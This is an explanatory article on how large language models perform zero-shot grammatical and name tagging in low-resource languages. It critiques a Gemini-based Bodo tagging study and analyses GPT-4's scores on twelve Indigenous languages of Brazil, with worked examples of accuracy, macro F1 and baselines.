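# Where zero-shot grammatical tagging by large language models fails in low-resource languages unlike English

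## What tagging is, how it is scored, and what zero-shot means

Grammatical tagging means labelling the words in a text. The most common form is part-of-speech (POS) tagging, which gives each word a grammatical class such as noun, verb or adjective. A related task, named entity recognition (NER), finds the names in a text and gives each one a type such as person, place or organisation. Linguists use tagged text to study how a language works, and programs for translation, parsing and spell-checking have long used tags as an early step. For decades, building a good tagger meant having people label many thousands of words by hand and training a program on the result. Large language models learn mostly from unlabelled text, and users can ask them for tags even in a language for which nobody has labelled anything.

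The shortcut matters most for low-resource languages, which have little digital text, little annotated data, or both. Version 2.17 of Universal Dependencies, a project that annotates many languages by one scheme, covered 186 languages. Fewer than 15 of them were African or African-based, according to *AfriSUD* (Buzaaba, Dione and colleagues, 2026), a collection of annotated texts in nine African languages. Many low-resource languages also differ from English in their grammar, and taggers often do worse on them. The cause may be the grammar, the shortage of text, or a label set that fits the language badly, and accuracy alone seldom shows which.

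### Labels for words and labels for names

A tagger labels units called tokens. The English sentence "Maria Silva joined the Bank of Uganda in Kampala." has ten tokens, counting the full stop.

| Token | Part of speech | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Maria | PROPN (proper noun) | person |
| Silva | PROPN | person |
| joined | VERB | – |
| the | DET (determiner) | – |
| Bank | PROPN | organisation |
| of | ADP (adposition) | organisation |
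| Uganda | PROPN | organisation |
| in | ADP | – |
| Kampala | PROPN | place |
| . | PUNCT (punctuation) | – |

NER groups tokens as well as labelling them. Under the simpler schemes, "Bank of Uganda" is one organisation, and "Uganda" inside it is not labelled separately as a place. Some label sets divide the broad entity types into narrower, fine-grained ones, such as a nationality or a kind of place.

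The part-of-speech labels in the table come from UPOS, the set of 17 labels used by Universal Dependencies. The project's page *Universal POS tags* sorts them into three groups. The open classes, which readily take in new words, are nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and interjections. The closed classes are adpositions (prepositions and postpositions), auxiliaries, determiners, numerals, particles, pronouns, and coordinating and subordinating conjunctions. The third group is punctuation, symbols and X, a leftover label for items such as foreign words. A slightly different distinction separates content words, which are nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, from function words, which are small grammatical words such as pronouns, conjunctions and adpositions. The sentence about Maria Silva has six content words and three function words.

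The share of function words in a sentence depends heavily on the language. *Universal Dependencies* (de Marneffe, Manning and colleagues, 2021) compares the English "the dog chased the cat from the room" with its Finnish equivalent, *koira jahtasi kissan huoneesta*. The English has eight words and the Finnish four (dog, chased, cat, room), tagged noun, verb, noun, noun. Finnish has no articles, and the ending *-sta* on the word for "room" means "from". Names take the same endings, so "from Helsinki" is the single word *Helsingistä*, in which the stem also changes. An NER system must recognise the city in that form and follow the annotators' rule for the ending.

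Languages can share a label set but use different tests for what counts as, say, an adjective. De Marneffe and colleagues assume that every word in every language fits one of the 17 classes, but they leave the criteria to each language. In Wolof, a language of Senegal, the word *gaaw* corresponds to English "quick" but needs no "be" to form a predicate. Dione, Adelani and colleagues (2023) explain in *MasakhaPOS*, a tagging dataset for 20 African languages, that Wolof expresses such notions with verbs. Anyone who tags *gaaw* from its English translation will call it an adjective.

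### Kinds of grammatical difference

Linguists have traditionally placed languages on a scale by how much they pack into a word. Isolating languages use few or no affixes. Yorùbá forms a plural by putting a separate word, *àwọn*, before the noun. Agglutinative languages build words from chains of separable pieces, as in Turkish *ev-ler-in*, "of the houses", where *-ler* marks the plural and *-in* the genitive. In fusional languages, one indivisible ending carries several meanings. In Russian *stol-ov*, "of tables", *-ov* marks both genitive and plural. Templatic languages set a consonant root into a vowel pattern. Hebrew forms *šamar-ti*, "I guarded", and *ʔe-šmor*, "I will guard", from the root *š-m-r*.

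The standard examples of the four types are Chinese, Turkish, Latin and Modern Standard Arabic. In their World Atlas of Language Structures chapter *Fusion of Selected Inflectional Formatives*, Bickel and Nichols object that the scale conflates several properties that vary independently, including how firmly a marker attaches to its host and how many meanings it carries. Their companion chapter, *Exponence of Selected Inflectional Formatives*, covers the second property and puts Finnish, often a textbook agglutinative language, with Russian among the languages that merge case and number. Wolof is also hard to classify. Buzaaba and colleagues call it agglutinative, while Dione and colleagues contrast it with the "very morphologically-rich" Bantu languages. These disagreements affect any experiment that sorts languages into the four types and compares average scores.

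In the Japanese sentence *John ga tegami o yonda*, "John read the letter", the verb comes last, after the object. This is the most common word order among the world's languages. Dryer's *Order of Subject, Object and Verb* counts this order in 564 of 1,376 languages and the English order in 488. A tagger that has learned from English that verbs usually come between two nouns has learned the wrong pattern for most of the 1,376.

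A language has noun classes when other words change form to agree with the type of noun. English has only a faint counterpart, the choice between "he", "she" and "it". Corbett, in *Number of Genders*, treats noun classes and genders as one kind of system, and counts around 20 classes in a typical Bantu language if singular and plural are counted separately. Güldemann and Fiedler (2021) give the Swahili example *m-toto yu-le m-moja a-me-anguka*, "that one child has fallen", in which the words for "that", "one" and "has fallen" each carry a prefix that agrees with the class of "child".

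Universal Dependencies tags whole words rather than the meaningful pieces inside them, though it does separate clitics, which are reduced words that attach to a neighbouring word. So the chiShona *ndakazomuona*, "I eventually saw him", is one token with one tag, although it contains a subject marker and an object marker, among other pieces. In AfriSUD, however, the Efik team split *emetem*, "you had cooked it", into a pronoun, a tense marker and a verb root, while the isiXhosa team kept comparable verbs whole. The same misunderstanding of a verb can therefore produce one tagging error in isiXhosa and three in Efik, which is a reason to be careful when ranking languages by accuracy.

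### Three procedures that share a name

Zero-shot tagging means tagging with no labelled examples in the target language, either in task training or in the prompt. Researchers use "zero-shot cross-lingual" for three quite different procedures.

One zero-shot approach is to prompt a model directly. In *Comparing LLM prompting with Cross-lingual transfer performance*, Adelani, Doğruöz and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 an instruction in English, a list of the 17 labels and the sentence as a list of words, and asked for a list of word–label pairs in the same order. The model has to supply the word meanings, the grammar and the Universal Dependencies rules for applying the labels. Zero-shot in this sense does not mean that the language is new to the model. GPT-4's pretraining data may have included a great deal of text in the language or none, and outside researchers can usually only guess how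 much.

Tag projection starts with an English translation of the sentence. A person or program tags the English, matches each English word to its counterpart, and copies the labels across. This works for the Finnish example, where *koira* gets NOUN from "dog", *jahtasi* gets VERB from "chased", and the labels of "the" and "from" are not copied because no separate Finnish words match them. It fails when *huoneesta* is wrongly matched to "from" and gets its label. It also fails when word classes differ between the two languages, as with Wolof *gaaw*, which would be tagged as an adjective even if every other step were correct. The method also needs a reliable translation, which is scarce for languages with little text.

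In the remaining procedure, researchers fine-tune a multilingual encoder, a model that turns text in many languages into numerical representations, on labelled English. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's parameters. They then run the tagger unaltered on another language, without a prompt or a translation. Adelani and colleagues did this with 12,544 labelled English sentences and XLM-R, an encoder pretrained on 100 languages. The approach relies on the encoder giving similar representations to words that behave alike across languages, which is doubtful when the pretraining text contained nothing in the target language. The labels can also come from languages other than English, and Dione and colleagues tried seven source languages, including Romanian and Wolof. Researchers sometimes first adapt the encoder on unlabelled text in the target language, such as a Bible translation,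 and still call the result zero-shot because they use no labels in that language.

All three are forms of cross-lingual transfer, which uses what a model learned in one language, or a label set made for that language, to do the task in another. Few-shot prompting adds a few labelled sentences of the target language to the prompt. It can still depend on far more annotated data than the prompt contains. *Arabic Morphosyntactic Tagging and Dependency Parsing with Large Language Models* (Adel, Alhafni and Habash, 2026) puts at most ten examples into a prompt, but draws them from a pool of 15,000 annotated sentences.

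### Counting the errors

Token accuracy is the number of correctly labelled tokens divided by the total number of tokens. If a tagger mislabels only "joined" (as an adjective) and "Bank" (as a common noun) in the ten-token sentence about Maria Silva, its accuracy is 80%. Both errors are among the six content words, where accuracy is four out of six, or 67%. The overall score is higher because the tagger also labelled the full stop and three short function words correctly.

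A tagger with high token accuracy can also make errors in many sentences. Manning's *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%* reports that English taggers in 2011 tagged about 97.3% of tokens correctly, but only 56% of sentences without any errors. If errors were independent, that token accuracy would produce the same 56% for sentences of 21 words.

Macro F1 gives rare labels the same weight as common ones. For each label, precision is the share of tokens given that label that should have it, and recall is the share of tokens that should have the label and were given it. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), and macro F1 is the plain average of F1 over the labels. If the tagger's only error in the example sentence is to label "the" as an adposition, accuracy is 90%. The determiner label scores 0 because the tagger missed its only instance, the adposition label scores 0.8, and the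 other three score 1, so macro F1 is 0.76. If the tagger's only error were instead to label "Kampala" as a verb, accuracy would still be 90% but macro F1 would be 0.91. Macro F1 exposes failures that accuracy hides. In Dione and colleagues' results, for example, the best tagger averaged 15.9% on interjections and 89.4% overall. Macro F1 is also unstable on a small test set, since a label that occurs once can move the whole average.

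Name tagging is usually scored with entity-span F1, which counts a predicted name as correct only if its first token, last token and type are all right. If a system finds Maria Silva and Kampala but marks "the Bank of Uganda" where the annotators marked "Bank of Uganda", it has labelled nine of the ten tokens correctly, including every token of the bank's name. But the bank counts as both a wrong prediction and a missed name, so precision, recall and F1 are all two thirds. A system that missed the bank entirely would score 0.8, because it would have no wrong predictions. A low span F1 can therefore come from disagreement over articles or case endings as easily as from failure to notice names.

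When each word carries several grammatical features, taggers can be scored by exact-bundle accuracy, the share of words for which every feature is right. Adel and colleagues call this All Tags. Their scheme for Arabic has 14 features per word. For *blAdk*, "your homeland", the bundle includes noun, masculine, plural, genitive and an attached "your". An analysis that gets only the case wrong has 13 of the 14 features right but scores zero for the word. A system that was right 95% of the time on each feature, with independent errors, would get about 49% of bundles right. Adel and colleagues also report a Tag F1, which gives credit for partly correct bundles. They average it over features, so it differs from the macro F1 of a POS study.

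### What to hold a score against

A tagger that always answers "noun" gets three of the eight English words right in the sentence about the dog, or 37.5%, and three of the four words in the Finnish version, or 75%. A score of 50% would therefore beat this baseline on the English sentence but fall well below it on the Finnish one. Two sentences are too few to estimate the average for either language, and on the sentence about Maria Silva the same tagger would score zero, because all the nouns there are proper nouns. The baseline has to be calculated from the test set being used. In general, though, where affixes replace function words, nouns and verbs make up more of the text, and always answering "noun" scores higher.

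The upper reference point is a supervised tagger, one trained on labelled text in the same language. For well-resourced languages the standard is about 97 to 98%. Adelani and colleagues' XLM-R taggers reached 98.0% on English and 97.8% on Portuguese when trained on each. That standard is too strict for a language with a small treebank. With roughly 750 training sentences per language, Dione and colleagues' best model ranged from 78.9% on Igbo to 98.4% on Kinyarwanda. A supervised figure for the language itself, where one exists, is the fairer comparison, provided that both systems are tested on the same sentences.

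Human annotators also disagree about tags. When two AfriSUD annotators independently labelled the same sentences, they chose the same UPOS label for 97.0% of tokens in Runyankore, 95.2% in Efik, 89.6% in Kinyarwanda and 82.0% in Yorùbá, though the Yorùbá figure comes from only 110 sentences. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, ranged from 0.79 for Yorùbá to 0.96 for Runyankore. Some of the difficulty comes from ambiguous words. Yorùbá *ni* can be a copula, a main verb or a conjunction, and Kinyarwanda *gukora* can mean either "to do" or "the act of doing".

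Annotator agreement can be measured by token or by sentence. In MasakhaPOS, the annotators of four languages, including Setswana, agreed on fewer than half of the sentences, but this is compatible with high agreement on individual tokens. Setswana sentences in that collection average 28 tokens, and two people who agreed on 97% of tokens would agree on only about 43% of sentences that long.

A trained tagger can match the final labels more often than human annotators match each other, because the team settles its differences in discussion and the tagger can learn the conventions that result. Dione and colleagues' best tagger scored 95.0% on Yorùbá, well above the 82.0% agreement between AfriSUD annotators, on a different but overlapping body of text. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because the MasakhaPOS annotators corrected a model's output for most sentences instead of tagging them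 from scratch. A zero-shot model gets no labelled examples from which to learn a team's conventions. If it differs from the reference about as often as two native speakers differ from each other, those errors are weak evidence that it analyses the grammar incorrectly.

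## Bodo: copying tags from English with Gemini 2.0

About 1.5 million people speak Bodo, most of them in Assam in Northeast India. It is a Tibeto-Burman language unrelated to Hindi, but both use the Devanagari script. Digital text in Bodo is scarce, though AIKosh, an Indian data portal, lists a collection of nearly 490,000 sentences.

In *Comparative Study of Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer for Bodo POS and NER Tagging*, Narzary, Brahma and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental to try to tag Bodo by tag projection, copying tags from English. They concluded that the model handled small grammatical words better than nouns and verbs, and they blamed much of the trouble on the differences between English and Bodo grammar. A single Bodo sentence is enough to show that this explanation is plausible, but the paper's figures give it little support.

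### Two ways of copying

According to the paper, the translation method first uses spaCy, a standard text-processing program, to tag the words of an English sentence. Gemini then translates the sentence into Bodo and copies the English labels onto the Bodo words. Rules of thumb based on context and grammatical function supply labels for Bodo words with no clear English counterpart, but Narzary and colleagues do not list these rules. The output has one Bodo word per line, followed by its part of speech and its name type.

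A diagram in the same paper shows a simpler process without spaCy, in which Gemini translates the sentence, transfers the tags and prints both tagged sentences in response to a single prompt. Gemini probably did at least some of the English tagging, because the results include the name types MED, FOOD and MEASUREMENT, which spaCy's English models do not produce.

The sentence-pair method gives Gemini an English sentence and an existing Bodo translation, so Gemini does not have to write any Bodo and only has to copy the tags from the English to the Bodo. The pairs come from the health and tourism texts of TDIL, an Indian government programme for language technology.

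Narzary and colleagues assume that Gemini internally matches words between the English and Bodo sentences and copies the tags across, a mechanism they call a "black box". Gemini could equally have tagged the Bodo words directly, using Bodo it learned in pretraining. The study did not test Gemini on the Bodo sentences alone, which would have shown how much the English helped.

Neither method can tag ordinary Bodo text that has no translation, which is what most people who want tags have. The translation method works only on Bodo that Gemini has just written, and the sentence-pair method needs an English version of the text.

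### One sentence, word by word

A Bodo sentence shows why copying tags from English is hard. *Differential Case Marking in Bodo* (Haokip and Brahma, 2018) glosses *ang-w Nuri-nw rang-khwu hw-bai-mwn* as "I gave money to Nuri". Hyphens separate the parts of each word, and *w* can stand for a vowel. The table compares the correct tags with the ones a naive program would produce by copying the English tags in order (PRON, VERB, NOUN, ADP, PROPN).

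| Bodo word | Pieces | Right tag | Copied by position | Copied by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ang-w* | I + subject marker | PRON | PRON | PRON |
| *Nuri-nw* | Nuri + "to" | PROPN | VERB | PROPN or ADP |
| *rang-khwu* | money + object marker | NOUN | NOUN | NOUN |
| *hw-bai-mwn* | give + perfect + past | VERB | ADP | VERB |

Copying tags by position gets two of the four right, one of them only because "money" happens to come third in both sentences. Bodo puts the verb last, so *Nuri-nw* gets the tag for "gave". Copying by meaning does much better, but *Nuri-nw* corresponds to two English words with different tags, so the program has to choose between them. If it links *Nuri-nw* to "to", it will tag a person's name as an adposition.

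The study's data show how often this happens. Across both methods, the English sentences contain 500 tokens, including 62 adpositions, 44 determiners and 26 auxiliaries. The Bodo sentences contain 450 tokens, with only 25 adpositions, 21 determiners and 6 auxiliaries, but they have more common nouns (125 against 89) and verbs (59 against 40). If tags are copied one for one, 80 English function-word tags have no matching Bodo function word, and 55 Bodo nouns and verbs have no English noun or verb to take a tag from.

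Words for qualities cause a different problem. "Wine is good" is *zwu-wa mwzang*, literally "wine good". Copying the English tag makes *mwzang* an adjective, but Haokip and Brahma treat it as a stative verb. Stassen's entry in the World Atlas of Language Structures, *Datapoint Bodo / Predicative Adjectives*, likewise classes Bodo among the languages that encode such predicates like verbs. Wolof *gaaw* causes the same problem.

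In *Dabla-ya music-khwu mwzang mwn-w*, "Dabla likes a particular music", *mwzang* and a verb meaning "feel" together translate "likes". Copying the English tag now makes *mwzang* a verb, because the English wording has changed. Elsewhere in the same article, the combination appears as one word, *mwjang-mwn-w*, "love", so the number of words to tag also depends on the spelling.

A suffix can also be all that distinguishes a noun from a verb. In *bar-a bar-dwng*, "the wind blows", *bar* means both "wind" and "blow". The ending *-a* marks the subject and *-dwng* marks an actual event. Without *-a* the sentence means "a wind blows", so *-a* also functions partly like an English article.

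### What the linguist reported

Narzary and colleagues drew five sentences at random from the health texts and five from the tourism texts. A linguist fluent in Bodo judged a sample of ten tagged Bodo sentences, five from each method.

With the translation method, tags for adpositions, conjunctions, determiners and pronouns were mostly right. Accuracy on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs was "considerably lower", which the paper attributes to Bodo verb conjugation and noun declension, and to ambiguous translations. It gives no examples of errors. The sentence-pair method, which supplies a finished Bodo translation, produced POS tags of about the same quality, with similar mistakes on content words.

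The translation method found some names of places and organisations, but it often split or missed multi-word names and largely failed on fine-grained types. The sentence-pair method did noticeably better on places, organisations, persons and dates, but it still had trouble telling persons from nationality groups and one kind of time expression from another.

The nationality label, NORP, covers nationalities and religious or political groups. It comes from English annotation, and Narzary and colleagues suggest that it may have no clear equivalent in Bodo. The difficulty may be partly due to the script. English writers capitalise "Indian" even when it is an adjective, as in "Indian doctors", so it looks like a name, whereas Devanagari, in which Bodo is written, has no capitals. *Part-of-speech tagger for Bodo language using deep learning approach* (Pathak, Narzary and colleagues, 2024), a study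 that trained taggers on hand-labelled Bodo, describes the same overlap between names and adjectives in POS tagging. In "Bodo language", the word "Bodo" is a proper noun used as an adjective, and the study's tagger sometimes got it wrong.

Narzary and colleagues also blame mistranslation in both methods. This makes sense for the translation method but is odd for the sentence-pair method, which starts from a finished translation. However, the sentence-pair prompt printed in the paper still opens with an instruction to translate.

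*BM25-Augmented Many-Shot Translation for Low-Resource North-Eastern Indian Languages* (Dhawan, Driggers-Ellis and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with up to 129 example translations in each prompt. The model's English-to-Bodo translations scored 48.2 out of 100 on ChrF++, which measures overlap in characters and words with a reference translation. Its Bodo-to-English translations scored 62.1, though scores for different target languages are only roughly comparable. Gemini occasionally wrote Bodo that looked like Hindi, but stopped doing so when the prompt identified the language explicitly. Narzary and colleagues gave their older model no examples, so their translation method probably started from worse Bodo than this.

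### Ten errors in 450 tokens

So far the results are a linguist's impressions. Narzary and colleagues write that calculating precision, recall and F1 was not feasible because Bodo had no public hand-labelled data to score against, yet they report all three, along with accuracy. In their table, POS accuracy is 0.96 to 1.00 on Bodo, depending on the method and the subject of the text, and 0.99 on English. Those numbers seem inconsistent with the "moderate" accuracy described in the text.

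The appendix lists each label's recall and token count, which together give the number of errors. It has 469 rows, but 19 are blank, and the scoring counted those as correct. The other 450 tokens include 44 punctuation marks. The figures imply ten POS errors, of which six are on verbs, three on common nouns and one on a determiner. The 95% confidence intervals below are calculated from these counts by Wilson's method. Content words here include proper nouns.

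| Tokens | Number | Errors | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 450 | 10 | 97.8% | 96.0–98.8% |
| All except punctuation | 406 | 10 | 97.5% | 95.5–98.7% |
| Content words | 295 | 9 | 96.9% | 94.3–98.4% |
| Function words | 91 | 1 | 98.9% | 94.0–99.8% |
| Common nouns | 125 | 3 | 97.6% | 93.2–99.2% |
| Verbs | 59 | 6 | 89.8% | 79.5–95.3% |

The gap between content words and function words is two percentage points, and the intervals overlap almost entirely. If the ten errors were spread at random across these words, function words would have one or none about 27% of the time. The paper's counts therefore give very little support for its main claim about grammar.

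Verbs are the exception, making up 13% of the tokens but six of the ten errors, which is more than chance would easily produce. Four of the six come from one run on the health sentences, and the precision figures for that run imply that Gemini labelled at least one of the four verbs an adjective, as the *mwzang* example would lead us to expect. But six errors are very few, and if both methods worked on the same sentences, as the paper says, some may be the same verb counted twice.

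The repetition also makes the intervals too narrow, because they are calculated as if the 450 tokens were independent. Counting each sentence only once, with the same error rate, would widen the overall interval to about 95–99%, and allowing for the similarity of words within a sentence would widen it further. Ten sentences from two subjects are also weak evidence of how well the tagging would work on Bodo news, fiction or conversation.

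The bigger problem is that the reference labels were probably Gemini's own tags with some changes. The paper's contribution statement credits three co-authors with "manually verifying predicted tags and correcting translations". People who check a tag tend to leave it alone if it is defensible, so doubtful cases count in the model's favour. Gemini agreed with its Bodo reference more often than any pair of AfriSUD annotators, who labelled independently, agreed with each other. Such high agreement would be remarkable if people had labelled the Bodo text without seeing Gemini's tags, but it is expected if they started from those tags. A confidence interval cannot account for this bias.

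The name tags have the same weakness, and here the figures also contradict the text. The appendix implies 14 errors in 450 tokens, 261 of which are not part of any name. Gemini missed two of the 11 tokens labelled NORP, which covers nationality groups, and treated both as ordinary text. It tagged every person correctly and tagged nothing else as a person, so the reported confusion between persons and nationality groups does not appear in the tables. The tables also cannot show confusion among time expressions, because their only time label is DATE, on which 40 of 42 tokens were right. The linguist may have been looking at other sentences, or at tags from before the correction.

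Even the claim that sentence pairs help with names is uncertain. The tables use the headings PARALLEL and PROMPT without matching them to the two methods. The sentence-pair method is called "prompt-based" in the text, which suggests that it is PROMPT. But the diagram captions use "Prompt" for the translation method and "Parallel sentence" for the sentence-pair method. PROMPT has four name errors in 236 tokens, and PARALLEL has ten in 214. If the captions are right, translating from scratch was the better method and the main finding is reversed.

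Chance would produce a split at least this lopsided about one time in ten. The two sets of sentences may not match, because the English health sentences have 127 tokens under one heading and 142 under the other. The POS tagging results are consistent with the text, with five errors under each heading.

Finally, the discussion describes the findings as "based on a simulated experiment" with Gemini, without explaining "simulated". The word could be a careless way of saying "small-scale", or it could mean that Narzary and colleagues expected some of the reported behaviour but never observed it, which would explain the discrepancies between the prose and the tables.

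### Taggers trained on Bodo labels

Pathak and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the Gemini study, had already trained POS taggers on a hand-labelled Bodo corpus of about 30,000 sentences, or 240,000 tokens. Language experts had tagged it for a government project, and it came through TDIL, the programme that also supplied the sentence pairs. Its 34 labels follow an Indian national standard and would need converting to UPOS, but that would take much less work than labelling a new test set.

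Their best tagger combined BodoBERT, a small encoder they pretrained on 1.6 million tokens of Bodo, with a second set of word representations. It scored 80.4% on micro F1, which equals accuracy when every word gets exactly one tag. They then used this tagger to label more text, corrected the output by hand, and added 10,000 new items to the training data. The score rose to 84.9% on the same test set with its original labels. This is a sound way to use corrected machine output because none of it goes into the test set.

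Gemini, with no Bodo labels, appears to have beaten this supervised tagger by about 13 points. Part of the gap could be real, since Gemini is a far larger model and chose from a coarser set of labels. The supervised tagger's most common error was confusing common nouns, proper nouns and nouns of location. UPOS has no separate label for nouns of location, and capital letters mark proper nouns in the English sentences. Gemini tagged all 71 proper nouns correctly, which is the strongest sign in the study that projection may work. Lenient reference labels may explain some of the remaining gap, but measuring how much would require running Gemini on the 240,000 tokens.

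Results for names vary even more, because the test sets have little in common. In *Deep Learning based Named Entity Recognition for the Bodo Language*, Narzary, Brahma and colleagues (2024) reported an F-score of 99.35% on a dataset that they labelled themselves and then enlarged with altered copies of existing examples. Unless the test sentences are set aside before this step, near-copies of them can end up in the training data, and a score so close to perfect is a reason to wonder whether that happened here.

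*SampurNER* (Kaushik and Anand, 2026) provides a much firmer test. Kaushik and Anand took a large English dataset in which human annotators had labelled names with 66 fine-grained types, and projected the labels into 22 Indian languages. They put markers around each name before translating a sentence, and discarded the translation if the markers went missing or changed the rest of it. For Bodo, they kept about 168,000 of 188,000 sentences. At least two native speakers then annotated 1,000 of the Bodo sentences, with a kappa of 0.80. A multilingual encoder fine-tuned on the projected Bodo data reached a micro F1 of 62.6% on those sentences.

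That is far below the 0.97 in the Gemini study, but the 0.97 is token accuracy, which includes ordinary words, and it covers broader types. A fairer comparison for Kaushik and Anand's figure is between the same encoder's scores on English, 66.0%, and on the projected Bodo test data, 65.1%. Choosing among 66 types is evidently difficult in English too. Their error analysis does show a problem with Bodo. Wrong types account for 15.7% in Bodo against 9.8% in English, while errors in where a name starts and ends are slightly rarer in Bodo, at 13.2% against 15.6%. This agrees with Narzary and colleagues' view that English categories fit Bodo poorly, and it rests on far more data. Some of the extra type errors may still come from the translation, since native speakers rated the Bodo sentences 3.65 out of 5 for meaning.

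Recent work on Bodo has mostly been about names and translation. *FiNERVINER* (Kaushik and Anand, 2026) adds another set of fine-grained name labels for Bodo, Manipuri and Mizo, projected through parallel text. *NE-BERT* (2026), an encoder for nine other languages of the region, reports POS results for Khasi, Mizo and Nagamese and leaves transfer to Bodo for future work. Nobody seems to have repeated the Gemini experiment with a newer model. The obvious way to do so would be to give the model Bodo sentences from the hand-tagged corpus, without English, and compare its tags with the labels people chose before any model had seen the text.

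## Twelve Indigenous languages of Brazil tagged by GPT-4

In 2024, Adelani and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 12 Indigenous languages of Brazil. The Bodo study had no independent labels to score Gemini against, but they could score GPT-4 against existing Universal Dependencies treebanks. GPT-4 tagged an average of 33.8% of tokens correctly in these languages, compared with 91.9% in English and 92.4% in Portuguese. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4, so these scores are weak evidence of how well a current model would tag the same sentences.

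Eight of the languages are Tupian: Akuntsu, Guajajara, Kaapor, Karo, Makurap, Munduruku, Nheengatu and Tupinambá. Bororo and Xavante are Macro-Jê, Apurinã is Arawakan and Madi-Jarawara is Arawan. Most Indigenous languages of Brazil are agglutinative and polysynthetic, so a single verb can express what English would need a clause to say. They also tend to mark who did what to whom on the verb, whereas Latin marks it on the nouns.

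Very little text exists in any of the 12 languages. The sentences in the Karo treebank come from the only grammatical description of the language, an unpublished 1999 thesis, and from a privately published dictionary, according to Universal Dependencies' *UD Karo TuDeT*. Adelani and colleagues found a Bible translation for seven of the languages and no usable unlabelled text for the other five.

### The scores

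The prompt did not name the language, so GPT-4 had to identify it from the words. The table compares GPT-4's accuracy on the sentences it tagged with that of XLM-R trained on Portuguese labels. The last column gives the share of the most common tag in each treebank, from Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics*.

| Language | Sentences scored | GPT-4 | XLM-R from Portuguese | Commonest tag |
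|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akuntsu | 267 of 343 | 49.5% | 36.8% | 28% |
| Tupinambá | 458 of 581 | 47.2% | 41.8% | 32% |
| Apurinã | 134 of 152 | 42.6% | 40.2% | 30% |
| Bororo | 161 of 371 | 41.3% | 23.0% | 26% |
| Nheengatu | not reported, of 1,239 | 41.2% | 31.7% | at least 18% |
| Xavante | 128 of 148 | 36.5% | 29.9% | 20% |
| Guajajara | 914 of 1,182 | 36.2% | 32.1% | 28% |
| Madi-Jarawara | 18 of 20 | 33.0% | 27.9% | 28% |
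| Kaapor | 20 of 83 | 32.3% | 9.5% | at least 24% |
| Karo | 172 of 674 | 27.7% | 19.8% | 24% |
| Munduruku | 82 of 158 | 18.2% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Makurap | 8 of 37 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 33% |
| Average | | 33.8% | 25.7% | at least 27% |

The average gives every language equal weight, so eight Makurap sentences, perhaps 40 words, count as much as 914 Guajajara sentences. Without Makurap, the average would be 36.9%. Makurap's score of exactly zero is odd because a third of the words in its sentences are verbs. GPT-4 would score zero if it gave every unfamiliar word X, the label for words that fit no other category, but this is only a guess because Adelani and colleagues do not break the results down by label.

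GPT-4's scores on English and Portuguese show that it could follow the instructions and apply the labels fairly well in languages it knew. Trouble with the output format or the Universal Dependencies conventions can therefore explain only a small part of the drop in its scores on the Indigenous languages.

XLM-R, whose pretraining text includes no Indigenous language of Brazil, did worse than GPT-4 on average. Trained on tagged English text, it scored 21.9% on the same sentences. Training on Portuguese instead raised this to 25.7% and improved the score on every language. Borrowed words may explain part of the gain from Portuguese. For example, the Portuguese word *cruz*, "cross", is among the ten most frequent noun forms in Universal Dependencies' Tupinambá treebank.

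For the seven languages with a Bible, Adelani and colleagues continued XLM-R's pretraining on the translation, then trained it on the Portuguese labels. This raised the average for those languages from 25.3% to 29.9%, while GPT-4 scored 34.3%. The adapted XLM-R narrowly beat GPT-4 on Apurinã, Guajajara and Madi-Jarawara. Kaapor gained 12.1 points, and Xavante lost 0.6. The Guajajara Bible has 33,757 sentences, about four times as many as the others, but Guajajara gained only 5.0 points, compared with 4.5 for Apurinã. Since the Bibles added text but no labels, the gains are evidence that lack of text was part of the problem. However, the gains are small, and a Bible is an unusual sample of any language.

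The two African languages in the study, Wolof and Yorùbá, are better evidence on whether distance from English grammar is the main obstacle. XLM-R trained on English labels scored 22.5% on Yorùbá, almost the same as its 23.0% average on the full Brazilian treebanks. GPT-4 scored 75.4% on Yorùbá and 64.8% on Wolof, and tagged every sentence in both. If distance were the main obstacle, GPT-4 should have scored poorly on Yorùbá too. Adelani and colleagues think that GPT-4's pretraining included some African languages and probably none of the Brazilian ones. That is plausible, but Yorùbá grammar may also be easier, because a Yorùbá word keeps much the same form from one sentence to the next, whereas a polysynthetic verb may appear in a given form only once.

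### The sentences GPT-4 did not tag

GPT-4 returned no tags for many sentences. One reply was that it could not tag words in "languages I'm not programmed to understand". Adelani and colleagues removed these sentences and compared GPT-4 with XLM-R on the same remaining ones, so the average leaves out the sentences on which GPT-4 failed completely.

Excluding Nheengatu, which has no reported count, GPT-4 tagged 2,362 of 3,749 sentences (63%). In Karo it tagged only 172 of 674. If the untagged sentences counted as wrong and were as long as the others, accuracy would fall from 27.7% to 7.1% in Karo and from 41.3% to 17.9% in Bororo. The average for the 12 languages would be about 24%, even if GPT-4 had tagged every Nheengatu sentence. XLM-R, the older method, averaged 23.0% with English labels and 27.1% with Portuguese labels on the full treebanks, so GPT-4's lead depends on leaving out the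 sentences GPT-4 did not tag.

Giving GPT-4 a zero for sentences it did not tag is harsh, because a linguist who wants a first draft to correct would rather get no answer than a page of wrong tags. The sentences it did tag were not easier in general, since XLM-R's average accuracy with Portuguese labels was slightly lower on them (25.7%) than on all the sentences (27.1%). They were easier for Karo, where XLM-R's accuracy rose from 14.9% to 19.8%, and much harder for Munduruku, where it fell from 27.1% to 14.8%. The bias comes mainly from counting only GPT-4's attempts.

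Some of the missing answers may be due to the prompt, which didn't name the language. Karo, Kaapor and Makurap, the three treebanks with almost no punctuation, each lost about three quarters of their sentences. Karo sentences also average only 3.4 words, which leaves little to identify the language by. Naming the language in the prompt might have helped, as it did in Dhawan and colleagues' Bodo translations.

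### A simpler program

A program that gave every token the most common tag in its language would average at least 27% on these treebanks. The exact figure is higher because the table uses the share of nouns for Kaapor and Nheengatu, where nouns are only the second most common tag. On average, GPT-4 beat this baseline by at most about six points, and XLM-R fell below it with either set of labels. On Munduruku, where 38% of tokens are nouns, GPT-4 scored less than half the baseline.

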